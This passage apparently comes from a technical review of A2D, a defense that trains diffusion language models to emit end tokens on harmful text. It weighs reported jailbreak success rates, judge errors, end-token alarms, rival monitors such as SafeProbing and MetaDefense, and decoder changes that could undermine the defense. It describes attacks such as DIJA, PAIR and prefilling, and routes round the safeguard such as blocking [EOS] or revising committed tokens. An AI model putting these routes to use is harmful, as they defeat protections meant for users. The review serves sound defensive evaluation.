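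Jeung and colleagues also ran all five attacks on LLaDA and Dream with requests from two other standard collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. On LLaDA, the attacks' average success rate with A2D was 2.8% for AdvBench and 5.3% for JailbreakBench, compared with 7.3% and 13.8% with VRPO. On Dream, it was 1.5% and 3.0% with A2D, compared with 25.3% and 22.0% with VRPO. ReNeLLM was again the exception, succeeding against LLaDA on AdvBench 12.5% of the time with A2D and 13.8% with VRPO. Almost all the rates for individual attacks in this test are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 requests per collection, so those two figures probably differ by a single request.

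The DIJA tests also used another collection of requests, StrongREJECT, and apparently more requests from each collection. A2D cut DIJA's success rate from between 77% and 92% to 1.3% or less in all nine combinations of model and collection. The protection against DIJA is clearly not limited to the 160 HarmBench requests.

### Attacks on the stopping behavior

Jeung and colleagues designed a stress test called fill-in-the-sentence. The attacker supplies a harmful answer with one sentence left blank, such as the final step of a set of instructions. A2D reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero on LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 and to zero on Dream, where every other method they tested stayed above 60%.

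The A2D paper describes these conditions as extreme, and they are for a model that has learned to refuse only at the start. For A2D, the test may be one of the easier ones. If the model learns to recognize harm from the visible text, a canvas full of harmful text provides plenty of evidence, and the training data contain many similar canvases. The PAIR and ReNeLLM results suggest that A2D has more trouble when little harmful text is visible. The test is still useful as further evidence that the protection carries over from scattered masks to long gaps.

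A second measurement helps explain the result. Jeung and colleagues repeated the comparison that had revealed shallow alignment, using LLaDA-1.5 with A2D. This time the KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the harmful answers in all three decoding orders.

The effect on the numbers can be large. Suppose the base model gives [EOS] a probability of 0.001 in the middle of a harmful answer, and the A2D model gives it 0.95 while leaving the relative shares of all other tokens alone. The divergence is then

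$$0.95\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.001} + 0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{0.999} \approx 6.4$$

compared with about 0.02 in the earlier example of a model with shallow alignment. But a model that ended every text would produce the same high curve, and Jeung and colleagues report no such curve for harmless answers. The measurement confirms that A2D acts late in a harmful answer, and other tests have to establish that it leaves harmless answers alone.

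Asking the model not to stop didn't help the attacker either. When Jeung and colleagues added a request for a very long answer to the ReNeLLM attack, its success rate fell from 17.5% to 13.1% on LLaDA and from 9.4% to 3.8% on Dream. With an instruction not to use [EOS], the rate was 12.5% on LLaDA and 1.9% on Dream.

The drop on LLaDA is small enough to be chance, and on Dream the extra sentence may have undermined the disguise that makes ReNeLLM work. These are the only attacks in the paper that target A2D specifically, and they are mild because the attacker only asks. A more determined attacker would study which requests get through and build on them.

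### The effect on ordinary abilities

A2D changed the scores on standard ability tests very little. Each cell gives the score before and after training, in percent:

| Model | General knowledge and reasoning | Mathematics | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
| Dream | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

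The other methods often reduced performance more than A2D did. Refusal training lowered LLaDA's mathematics score to 37.0%, and fine-tuning on safe answers lowered it to 30.1%. VRPO did about as well as A2D overall. The programming gain on the two LLaDA models probably has little to do with stopping, because fine-tuning on safe answers produced a similar gain.

The mathematics column somewhat understates how much the defense lowers math performance. It averages GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems, with GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Every version scored around 30% on GPQA, and guessing among its four options would give 25%, so the GPQA score has little room to fall. On LLaDA-1.5 the two scores together dropped by about four points, and most of that drop was probably in GSM8K.

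The evidence has a larger gap for long answers, where false [EOS] tokens should do the most damage. LLaDA had only 64 tokens for each GSM8K or programming answer and three for each MMLU answer, compared with 512 in the safety tests. Four of the six tests behind its general score require no writing, since the evaluation code only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given options. A version of LLaDA that regularly broke off after 200 tokens could therefore get the same capability scores.

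Dream provides better evidence. Its canvas had 256 positions for GSM8K, 768 for HumanEval and 1,024 for MBPP, and its average programming score did not change. But a short Python function fills only a fraction of such a canvas. Before releasing a model, a developer should ask it for long reports, stories and explanations on harmless subjects, and compare the length and completeness of its answers before and after training.

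### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest, the usual first check for over-refusal, includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. Jeung and colleagues report that all three models answered every one of these questions after A2D, while refusal training and VRPO made them refuse more often.

A perfect score is surprising because *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which tests a different defense for diffusion models, found that untreated LLaDA refused 20.7% of XSTest's safe questions, as counted by a safety classifier. A2D may have made LLaDA more likely to answer, since the retain set includes good answers to prompts that only look harmful. Or the two groups may have counted refusals differently. That could matter a great deal here, because a false alarm from A2D produces an empty answer, which a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count as compliance.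 Jeung and colleagues don't explain how they counted, so someone needs to check the 0% by reading the outputs.

The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on the test. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 5.2% of XSTest's safe questions but 67.2% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a larger collection built for the same purpose.

Jeung and colleagues used OR-Bench too, taking its 70 longest harmless prompts. These are the compliance rates, in percent, so higher is better:

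| Model | Untreated | A2D | VRPO | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 55.7 | 47.1 | 44.3 | 25.7 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 20.0 | 28.6 |
| Dream | 14.3 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 4.3 |

A2D beat the other trained versions on LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 and tied with VRPO on Dream. Compared with the untreated models, A2D reduced the number of prompts complied with from 39 to 33 on LLaDA and from 10 to 9 on Dream, but increased it from 32 to 38 on LLaDA-1.5. The total across the three models fell from 81 to 80.

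A2D may therefore have caused the fall on LLaDA, or the fall may be due to chance in a small sample. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 8. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would probably narrow the interval. We can learn almost nothing about A2D from Dream's result, because the untreated model already failed to comply with six prompts out of seven.

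### Empty answers and unreliable judges

A low attack success rate can mean that a model recognizes harm or that it has stopped working. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) makes this point about defenses in general and reports a measure of usefulness beside every success rate. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, Dream mostly produced [EOS] when it decoded from right to left without A2D, which they attribute to its origin in a left-to-right model. PAIR succeeded on 0.6% of requests in this setting and ReNeLLM on none, so reversing the order would be one of the best defenses in their paper if success rate were the only measure.

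A2D hasn't broken the models in this way, since their ability scores didn't collapse. Still, it would help to sort the outputs into complete answers, partial answers, written refusals and empty ones, and to report all four for both harmful and harmless requests.

Partial answers are hard to classify. In one example from Jeung and colleagues, a PAIR prompt told the model to begin with a particular compliant sentence. The model with A2D repeated the sentence with two words missing, then filled the rest of the canvas with [EOS]. It had presumably produced [EOS] in place of the two missing words, and the program removed those tokens. The response gives the attacker nothing useful, but someone searching for compliant openings would count it as a successful attack.

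Most studies leave such decisions to a judge, usually another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a judge's mistakes carry over into the success rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then, on average,

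$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 80% of answers are harmful, the judge flags 72.4% of them all, and nearly all of those flags are correct. If a defense lowers the harmful share to 1%, the judge flags 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms. At rates as low as A2D's, a developer can read every flagged answer, which would take a few minutes for 160 requests.

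A judge's mistakes also vary with the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates average 46% and 60%. They also mention an earlier study whose judge flagged answers containing only end tokens as harmful until the researchers filtered those answers out. A judge that made the same mistake with A2D would count the defense's successes as failures.

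Misses are more dangerous, because nobody looks at the answers a judge has passed. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of an answer could raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. Leaving gaps in a harmful answer also changes its style, so it could make a judge more likely to miss the harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that judges also become less reliable on the outputs of jailbreak attacks and on models they were not developed for. Both conditions apply when DIJA is used to attack a diffusion model.

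Studies of diffusion models show how far judges can disagree. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, two judges scored the same outputs from untreated LLaDA. Their scores were 78.7% and 82.0% under DIJA, but 58.7% and 75.7% under another attack that supplies part of the answer. Jeung and colleagues don't name the judge they used, so readers can't tell which kind of error to expect in their figures.

Untreated baselines vary between studies too. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, tested DIJA on HarmBench with 128-token answers and averaged the scores of two judges. DIJA succeeded 86.4% of the time against untreated LLaDA, close to Jeung and colleagues' 82.9%, but 46.5% of the time against untreated Dream, where Jeung and colleagues found 84.4%. Shorter answers and different judges may explain the gap, though it is odd that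 they would affect Dream so much and LLaDA so little. A defended model's result is therefore hard to interpret without the untreated result from the same setup.

### Two successes in 160

A2D's main result, 1.3% for DIJA on LLaDA, corresponds to 2 successes in 160 requests. Jeung and colleagues report it as 1.3 ± 0.0 because all three runs produced the same rate. That spread reflects only the randomness of generation, not how the rate might differ with another 160 requests. Because the three runs used the same requests, they don't amount to a sample of 480.

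The usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. With p = 0.0125 and n = 160, the interval runs from −0.5% to 3.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no successes, the interval has zero width, even though 160 failures don't prove that the attack can never work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula generally makes intervals too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

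One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 2 successes in 160, z²/2n is 0.0120 and the square root is 0.0107. The numerator is therefore 0.0245 ± 0.0210, and dividing by 1.024 gives 0.0239 ± 0.0205. The interval runs from 0.3% to 4.4%.

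The same calculation for the untreated model, at 82.9%, gives a range of about 76% to 88%, so chance can't explain the improvement. The difference between LLaDA's 1.3% and LLaDA-1.5's 3.5% could be due to chance, however. Dream's zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%. If the AdvBench test used all 520 requests in that collection, LLaDA's zero there is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

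Intervals of this kind are short enough to print beside each success rate. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) does this, for example giving 0.0 with a range of 0.0 to 1.9. But the intervals cover only sampling error. They are valid only if the requests are a random sample of what attackers will ask and the attacker tries once, as in the test. Jeung and colleagues instead took the first 160 requests on the list.

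### Attackers who try again

A single-attempt success rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Suppose the rate is 1.25% across 160 requests. If every request has the same 1.25% chance of getting through each time, an attacker who tries each one 50 times would succeed at least once on about 47% of them (1 − 0.9875⁵⁰). If two requests always succeed and the other 158 never do, the rate stays at 1.25% however often the attacker tries. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to run each request many times and record the results for each one.

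Repeating a request can matter as much as using a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and the judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of them. They note that some of the requests were barely harmful, which inflates the figure, and repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. Their comparison still casts doubt on tests that rely on single attempts, because many elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study scored below 60% on the same model.

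A2D almost eliminates DIJA and prefilling, but both attacks follow a fixed procedure. PAIR, which revises its requests in response to the model's replies, still succeeds on 12.3% of requests to LLaDA. A near-zero success rate against a fixed attack shows only that this attack no longer works, and someone who knows about the defense will look for another.

Independent tests are the best way to find out how much this matters, but there are very few. Jeung and colleagues presented A2D at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers there don't normally rerun experiments. Lee and colleagues discuss A2D but don't include it in their comparison. In *MaskForge*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of A2D, tuned to preserve usefulness, on Dream. It only slightly reduced the success of an adaptive attack that supplies text, and the model still lost much of its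 ability in mathematics. Both results differed too much from the original's to show how strong the original is, but the difference suggests that A2D's results depend heavily on the details of training. A developer who reproduces the method should rerun the whole test plan on the resulting model instead of relying on the published figures.

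## Using the end token's probability as an alarm

A2D also lets the operator monitor generation for harm. Jeung and colleagues propose using the [EOS] probability at each step as the signal. This takes no extra computation, because the decoding program already needs the same probabilities to choose tokens.

The paper describes two patterns. When the request is openly harmful, the [EOS] probability is high from the first step and the model refuses at once. When the request is disguised, the probability starts low and rises sharply as the text turns harmful. The second pattern occurred in the PAIR attack where the model repeated most of a compliant opening and then produced only [EOS]. The paper doesn't report how often disguised requests produce this rise, but it can't be every time, since PAIR still succeeded on 12.3% of requests to LLaDA.

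### Which position to read

The model computes an [EOS] probability for each unfilled position, and most of these probabilities depend more on length than on harm. Kim and colleagues found that the probability approaches 1.0 near the end of a long canvas before LLaDA has written anything, because [EOS] also serves as padding. A program that raised the alarm whenever any position passed 0.9 would therefore stop many harmless answers.

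A lower end-token probability at a position closer to the text can also mislead. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) examined a diffusion model called NLD-3B on harmless mathematics problems. When the decoding program fell back on a less certain guess and that guess was [EOS], the token's probability was about 0.64 to 0.70, and it typically landed 22 to 31 positions ahead of the written text. The paper attributes this to padding.

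Jeung and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the probability of [EOS] only at the leftmost masked position in the first step. Nearly every training response has at least one token, so padding is unlikely to explain a high probability there. Position 2 would be less reliable, because [EOS] belongs there when the right reply is just "okay". The first position should give a false alarm only when the right answer is empty, for example when a user asks for a list of errors and wants no output if there are none.

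Reading the signal later in the generation is harder, because the leftmost gap may be the place where a harmless answer ends. If A2D works like a classifier, the [EOS] probability p combines the probability of harm h with the ordinary chance of an ending g, and an operator who knew g could separate them:

$$h = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

Suppose p is 0.97. If g is 0.05, h is also about 0.97, but if g is 0.96, h is only 0.25. The operator could estimate g by running the model without A2D's LoRA correction, which would require a second pass at each reading. Jeung and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they measured the benefits of a threshold only at the first step.

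### Early rejection

In early rejection, the program stops without writing anything if the first reading of the end token's probability exceeds a threshold. On LLaDA-1.5 with A2D, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals six times faster on the 520 AdvBench requests, and the program wrongly rejected 1.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster, with a rise in over-refusal that the paper describes as modest. The same trade-off appeared on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream when speed was measured on HarmBench instead of AdvBench.

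With early rejection, A2D refused four of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, or 1.6% (95% Wilson interval 0.6% to 4.0%). It refused none without early rejection, so early rejection caused all four refusals.

Jeung and colleagues give no detection rate, but the speedups allow a rough estimate. Suppose a rejected request takes almost no time and every other request takes as long as before. Rejecting a share r of the requests then cuts the total time to 1 − r of what it was, a speedup of 1/(1 − r). By this formula, a sixfold speedup means the program rejected about 83% of the AdvBench requests, and a 19.3-fold speedup means about 95%.

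Most of this gain is in speed rather than safety. AdvBench's requests are openly harmful, and a model with A2D would refuse nearly all of them anyway. Both thresholds are also well above 0.5, and [EOS] must be the most likely token whenever its probability is above 0.5. A program that always takes the most likely token would therefore put [EOS] at the first position even without the alarm, if it filled that position first. To catch requests that the model would otherwise have answered, the operator would probably need a much lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

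Early rejection also can't catch a request that looks harmless until the answer develops, because it happens while the canvas is blank and the model has only the request as input. Prefilling and DIJA, however, put text on the canvas from the start, so even the first reading can reflect it.

### Ten thousand requests

An alarm with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Assume that the alarm detects 95% of the harmful ones and goes off for 1.6% of the others:

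| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | 158 | 9,742 |

Only 95 of the 253 alarms, or 38%, are correct. If 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful instead of 100, about 6% would be. Early rejection would also save little computation. It would skip nearly all the work on 253 requests, about 2.5% of the total, and more than half of that saving would come from rejecting harmless requests.

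The 158 false alarms are probably an overestimate for ordinary traffic, because XSTest's questions were chosen to look dangerous. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that safety filters' false alarms often came from words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" in harmless contexts, including historical and medical discussions. Most everyday requests contain no such words. If 5% of the harmless requests resembled XSTest's questions and the rest never set off the alarm, there would be about 8 false alarms instead of 158.

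Measurements from a different system also suggest a lower rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The defense refused 0.05% of production traffic. But it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a second classifier checks the first alarm before the system refuses anything, so we can't assume A2D would have the same rate.

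A service for toxicologists or security researchers might get many borderline questions, so its false-alarm rate could be close to the rate on XSTest or higher. An operator can measure this rate by first recording alarms without acting on them, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month.

### Measuring how well a warning fits

SafeProbing checks the answer repeatedly as a left-to-right model writes it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. They reasoned that the model's probabilities might signal the harm earlier, while the model was still writing the answer.

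At a random 20% of the steps, the program takes a copy of the text so far, adds "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If d₁ to d_n are the tokens of that continuation and s is the phrase before them, the score is their average loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid x, y_{\le t}, s, d_{<i})$$

A low loss means that the model assigns the warning a high probability. The program stops and returns a fixed refusal if the loss falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. In one harmful answer, the loss was 4.37 after a bland introduction, fell to 0.07 in the middle and rose to 5.29 after a closing remark about prevention, so a single check at the end would have missed it.

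The original model writes the answer, and a fine-tuned copy checks it. Zhao and colleagues trained the copy on about 1,000 examples to make the warning more likely after harmful text and less likely after harmless text. Across seven jailbreaks, SafeProbing cut the average attack success rate from 69.0% to 4.9% on Qwen2.5 and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral. Both models have about 7 billion parameters.

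The timing of the checks made a large difference on Qwen2.5. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 73.3% of the time without a defense and 71.2% with one check after the full answer. Checking at 5% of the steps cut the success rate to 6.9%, and checking at 20% cut it to 4.0%. Answers took 12% longer with checks at 5% of the steps and 48% longer at 20%, so 5% looks like the better tradeoff.

SafeProbing wrongly stopped 18 of XSTest's harmless questions on Qwen2.5 and 11 on Mistral. It was also weaker on some other models. DRA, an attack that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama-3.1, 31% on Qwen3 and 39% on GLM-4.

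The wording of the warning also matters. On Qwen2.5's answers to AutoDAN, the average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 2.28 for "against the law", which means nearly the same thing. A threshold of 2.0 therefore works only with the phrase it was set for.

### Asking the model for a label

*MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) trains a model to label a text as harmful or harmless when asked directly. The program asks about the request first, then about the partial answer at intervals, and stops if the model assigns "harmful" a higher probability than "harmless". The next check comes after 32 × P(harmless) tokens, so the model writes about 29 more tokens if that probability is 0.9 and about 18 if it is 0.55.

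MetaDefense is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model and then run the fine-tuned model for them. In the tests, the attacker hid 100 harmful examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000 and later sent harmful requests in the same format. The tests covered four formats, three of which had not appeared in the safety training. On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, these attacks succeeded 39% to 78% of the time after ordinary safety training, depending on the format, and 1.0% to 7.2% of the time with MetaDefense.

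The check on the request provided nearly all of the protection. Used alone, it held attack success rates to between 1.4% and 7.5%, while the checks on the partial answer alone left them between 10.4% and 32.8%. SafeProbing's results suggest that checking during the answer matters much more. Different attacks may explain this, since Jiang and Pan mostly wrapped requests in fixed templates, while several of the attacks on SafeProbing rewrote or disguised the request itself.

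The three methods compare as follows:

| | Early rejection with [EOS] | SafeProbing | MetaDefense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the program reads | Probability of [EOS] at the first gap | Fit of a warning phrase | Probabilities of two labels |
| When | Once, before any text | At 5% to 20% of steps | Before the answer, then at least every 32 tokens |
| False alarms | 1.6% of XSTest | 4.4% to 7.2% of XSTest | 0% to 1.4% on three ordinary tasks |
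| Extra time on harmless requests | None | 12% to 48% | About 1% |

MetaDefense's false-alarm rates cover only the check on the request and were measured on classifying film reviews, sorting news and solving mathematics problems. None of these tasks resembles a borderline question, so the low rates are not comparable with the XSTest figures. MetaDefense adds little running time because it reuses computation already done on the text. A mathematics answer took 3.67 seconds, compared with 3.62 after ordinary safety training, and a harmful request took 0.56 seconds instead of 4.77 because the program usually stopped early.

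### When the writer also raises the alarm

All three methods use the model, or a lightly tuned copy of it, to judge its own text. This saves memory. MetaDefense needed 26.3 gigabytes, half as much as a system with a separate classifier of the same size. The model's probabilities can also contain a warning that never appears in the output, as Wang and colleagues found in the unsafe answers of both LLaDA and Dream. Red flag tokens and Any-Depth Alignment use similar hidden signals.

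The main disadvantage is that one attack may defeat both the model writing the answer and the alarm. In A2D, the refusal and the monitor both depend on the [EOS] probability, so a request that keeps it low gets past both. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem for MetaDefense, because the attacker is changing the weights that produce the label. In Jiang and Pan's tests on Llama-2, a separate classifier let through no more than 0.9% of attacks, compared with up to 7.2% for MetaDefense. SafeProbing is somewhat less vulnerable because it checks the answer with a different copy of the model from the one that wrote it, but the two copies still share most of their training.

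A model's own signal can be most useful alongside a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe, a simple weighted sum of Claude's internal activations, and compared its scores with those of two external classifiers on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. The probe's errors overlapped less with an external classifier's than the two classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. In the production system, the probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the external classifier, so a false alarm from the probe uses some extra computation but the user usually doesn't notice.

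An operator could use A2D's [EOS] probability in the same way, though Jeung and colleagues have not tested this. In the example of 10,000 requests, suppose a second classifier checks the 253 alarms and confirms 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The operator would then refuse about 90 harmful requests and 8 harmless ones. The real number of harmless requests refused would probably be higher, because the two systems are likely to misclassify some of the same borderline questions.

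## Judging what the training cannot cover

A2D trains a model to give [EOS] a high probability when part of a harmful answer is visible. The decoding program then turns the model's probabilities into text. If that program works differently from the kind A2D was designed for, even a well-trained model can produce a harmful answer.

### What training changes and what it leaves alone

Let x_t be the canvas after step t, c the prompt and D the decoding program. One step of generation is then

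$$x_{t+1} = D\big(x_t,\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x_t)\big)$$

Training changes the parameters θ, and therefore the probabilities p_θ for a given canvas. The program D determines which canvases the model receives and what happens to the resulting probabilities. Liao and Li (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the State* that a different rule for committing tokens can change the whole course of generation even if the model, the prompt and the starting canvas are the same. For example, LLaDA's mathematics scores ranged from 12.9% to 73.8% depending on this rule alone.

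A high [EOS] probability in a gap therefore keeps harmful words out of the gap only if the program cooperates. A2D makes four assumptions about this:

| What A2D assumes | How an operator could break it without meaning harm | What a user of a hosted service would need to break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program obeys the end token | Holding back [EOS] because answers are too short | Control over decoding settings |
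| Committed tokens stay | Using a program that revises its own text | Permission to change half-finished output |
| The text on the canvas is the model's own | Offering infilling | An interface that accepts partly written answers |
| The canvas resembles those in training | Changing the order or the block length | A way to steer generation toward unusual canvases |

Someone who runs open weights can break all four, because they choose or write the decoding program themselves.

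Hosted services vary in how much they expose. *Re-Mask and Redirect* notes that Inception's Mercury 2 can stream its unfinished text to the user, and treats this as evidence that commercial products already give access to the generation process. Streaming gives an attacker more feedback than a finished answer would, but it doesn't let them change the canvas, so it doesn't by itself break any of the assumptions in the table.

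### Programs that override the end token

The effect of [EOS] depends on the program that processes the model's output. Suppose a model with A2D fills a six-position canvas with w₁ w₂ [EOS] w₄ w₅ [EOS]. A program that removes every [EOS] returns w₁ w₂ w₄ w₅, while one that cuts the text at the first [EOS] returns only w₁ w₂.

*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that Dream's original program keeps filling positions after an [EOS], although those positions don't affect the final output. To save time, the paper's version sets every later position to [EOS] as soon as one appears. This shortcut might well strengthen A2D, since one [EOS] early in the answer would turn the rest of the answer into [EOS].

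Other changes would weaken A2D's defense. Liu and colleagues tested whether LLaDA's tendency to stop early meant that it couldn't write long answers in a single block. They prevented the program from committing [EOS] at all, and LLaDA's score on GSM8K rose from 28.43% to 70.66%, although the model often repeated itself after reaching an answer. An operator who looked only at that score would have good reason to use this setting, but with an A2D model it would rule out [EOS], the one response that A2D trains the model to give to harmful text.

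*Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a milder change, which lowers the program's confidence in [EOS] during the early steps and restores it later. The paper calls this "EOS early rejection". Despite the similar name, it differs from the early rejection that Jeung and colleagues propose, in which the program rejects the request rather than the token.

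It is hard to predict how A2D will behave when the decoder lowers the scores for [EOS]. If the request is openly harmful and [EOS] scores highest at nearly every position, lowering all those scores by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the program may commit [EOS] anyway. If the request is disguised and ordinary words still score highest at some positions, the program will commit those words sooner, and they will influence every later prediction. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) notes that the settings for end tokens can alter the order in which a program commits tokens. Jeung and colleagues did not test A2D with a decoder that lowers [EOS] scores.

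### Programs that revise committed text

Some diffusion programs no longer treat committed tokens as final. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, introduced token editing as a way to speed up generation. As *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes it, the program compares each committed token with the model's current top prediction for the same position. If the two differ and the new token's probability is above a threshold, the program replaces the old token:

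$$x_i \leftarrow x_i^{*} \quad \text{if} \quad p_\theta(x_i^{*} \mid z) > \tau \ \text{ and } \ x_i^{*} \neq x_i$$

Here z is the current canvas, x_i* the top prediction and τ the threshold. *Targeted Remasking* proposes turning doubtful tokens back into blanks instead, so the model can fill them again later. Both methods are meant to correct mistakes.

It is unclear what either would do to an A2D model. A2D's loss covers only the masked positions, so its training doesn't determine what the model should predict at positions that already contain a word. Editing might replace harmful words with [EOS], which would help. But it might also replace a lone [EOS] between two words with a word that fits better, which would undo part of the refusal.

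An experiment by Liao and Li on harmless questions suggests how much the handling of committed text can matter. They gave Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA, 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts. The necessary evidence appeared on the canvas only at step 20 of 32, after the models had committed an answer. The ordinary program left that answer alone, and the models were right 41.3% of the time. Reopening the answer at step 24 raised accuracy to 55.6%, and also reopening the reasoning written before it raised accuracy to 96.7%.

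The old reasoning had biased the new answer toward the old one. Removing it made the models follow whatever evidence was present, true or false. When false evidence replaced the true evidence, they gave the planted wrong answer 90.0% of the time. A program that can revise its text is therefore easier both to correct and to manipulate.

The size of the effect depends on the model. On 100 questions with free-form answers, reopening the reasoning as well as the answer raised LLaDA's accuracy from 8% to 54% but Dream's only from 65% to 66%. Liao and Li did not test harmful requests, so their results don't show how the same treatment would affect a refusal.

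### Unfamiliar text on the canvas

The model's input contains tokens but no record of who wrote them. In another experiment, Liao and Li inserted the reasoning from a run with false evidence into a run of the same question with true evidence, and accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0%. The same words in shuffled order did not shift the answer toward the false answer, so the model was responding to coherent reasoning and not just to particular words.

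A2D depends less on this assumption than ordinary refusal training, because the model has trained on harmful answers it didn't write. But the training data doesn't include canvases that mix text from several sources or that combine a harmful answer with part of a refusal.

Even the model's own text can produce canvases unlike those in training. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) notes that ordinary training masks positions at random, regardless of the order in which the program will fill them. A program that commits the highest-confidence tokens first tends to produce more orderly canvases. In examples from *MDPO* (2025) with three quarters of the positions masked, random masking often left meaningless fragments, while confidence-based decoding left recognizable mathematical expressions. This difference shrank as the canvas filled.

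Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, found a related problem in LLaDA2.1. LLaDA2.1's developers had trained its editor to correct random wrong tokens, but in use it had to correct the model's own mistakes, which were fluent and confident. Training the editor on the model's own drafts generally improved accuracy. By analogy, A2D might work better on BeaverTails answers than on harmful text the model is writing. PAIR's higher success rate against A2D fits this, but PAIR also disguises the request, which may fully explain the higher rate.

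### Whether random masking already covers this

A2D's random masking is a good answer to much of this. Any arrangement of visible and missing words can occur in training, so if the model favors [EOS] on every canvas that contains harmful text, it shouldn't matter how the canvas came about. The tests support this, since A2D held up against DIJA in all five decoding orders and against requests not to use [EOS].

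The results are more impressive than they look, because random masking hardly ever produces the canvases that some of these orders create. In left-to-right decoding, the first k positions are full and the rest are empty. For an answer of L tokens, the probability that a random mask leaves exactly such a canvas, not counting blank and complete ones, is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\frac{k!\,(L-k)!}{L!}$$

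For L = 200 this is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If A2D's training used 1,733 harmful answers of 200 tokens, ten times each, it would on average have included fewer than one partly filled canvas of this kind. The model still stopped nearly every DIJA attack when decoding from left to right, so it must have generalized from other canvases. It may also generalize to some that no one has tested.

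The five orders, however, test only one of the four assumptions, that the canvas resembles those in training. DIJA and prefilling test another, because they put text on the canvas that the model didn't generate. In all these tests the program kept committed tokens in place and left [EOS] available. The instruction not to use [EOS] was part of the prompt, so the model could still produce [EOS], which it couldn't do if the program that picks its tokens blocked it.

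In this last case, the defense can fail even if training is perfect and covers every canvas. A program that does not commit [EOS] has to choose another token, however strongly the model favors [EOS], and harmful tokens may still be available.

Revised and mixed canvases are different. A model that had learned to recognize harm in any arrangement would stop on these too, but only experiments can show whether A2D generalizes that far. Existing experiments give some reason to doubt it, since PAIR's success rate against LLaDA with A2D ranged from 8.8% to 22.5% even among the five ordinary orders.

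### Ordinary variation and deliberate interference

An operator who changes the decoding order or turns on token editing is trying to get better or faster answers, and may weaken A2D by accident. An attacker who controls the program can search for the change that weakens A2D most.

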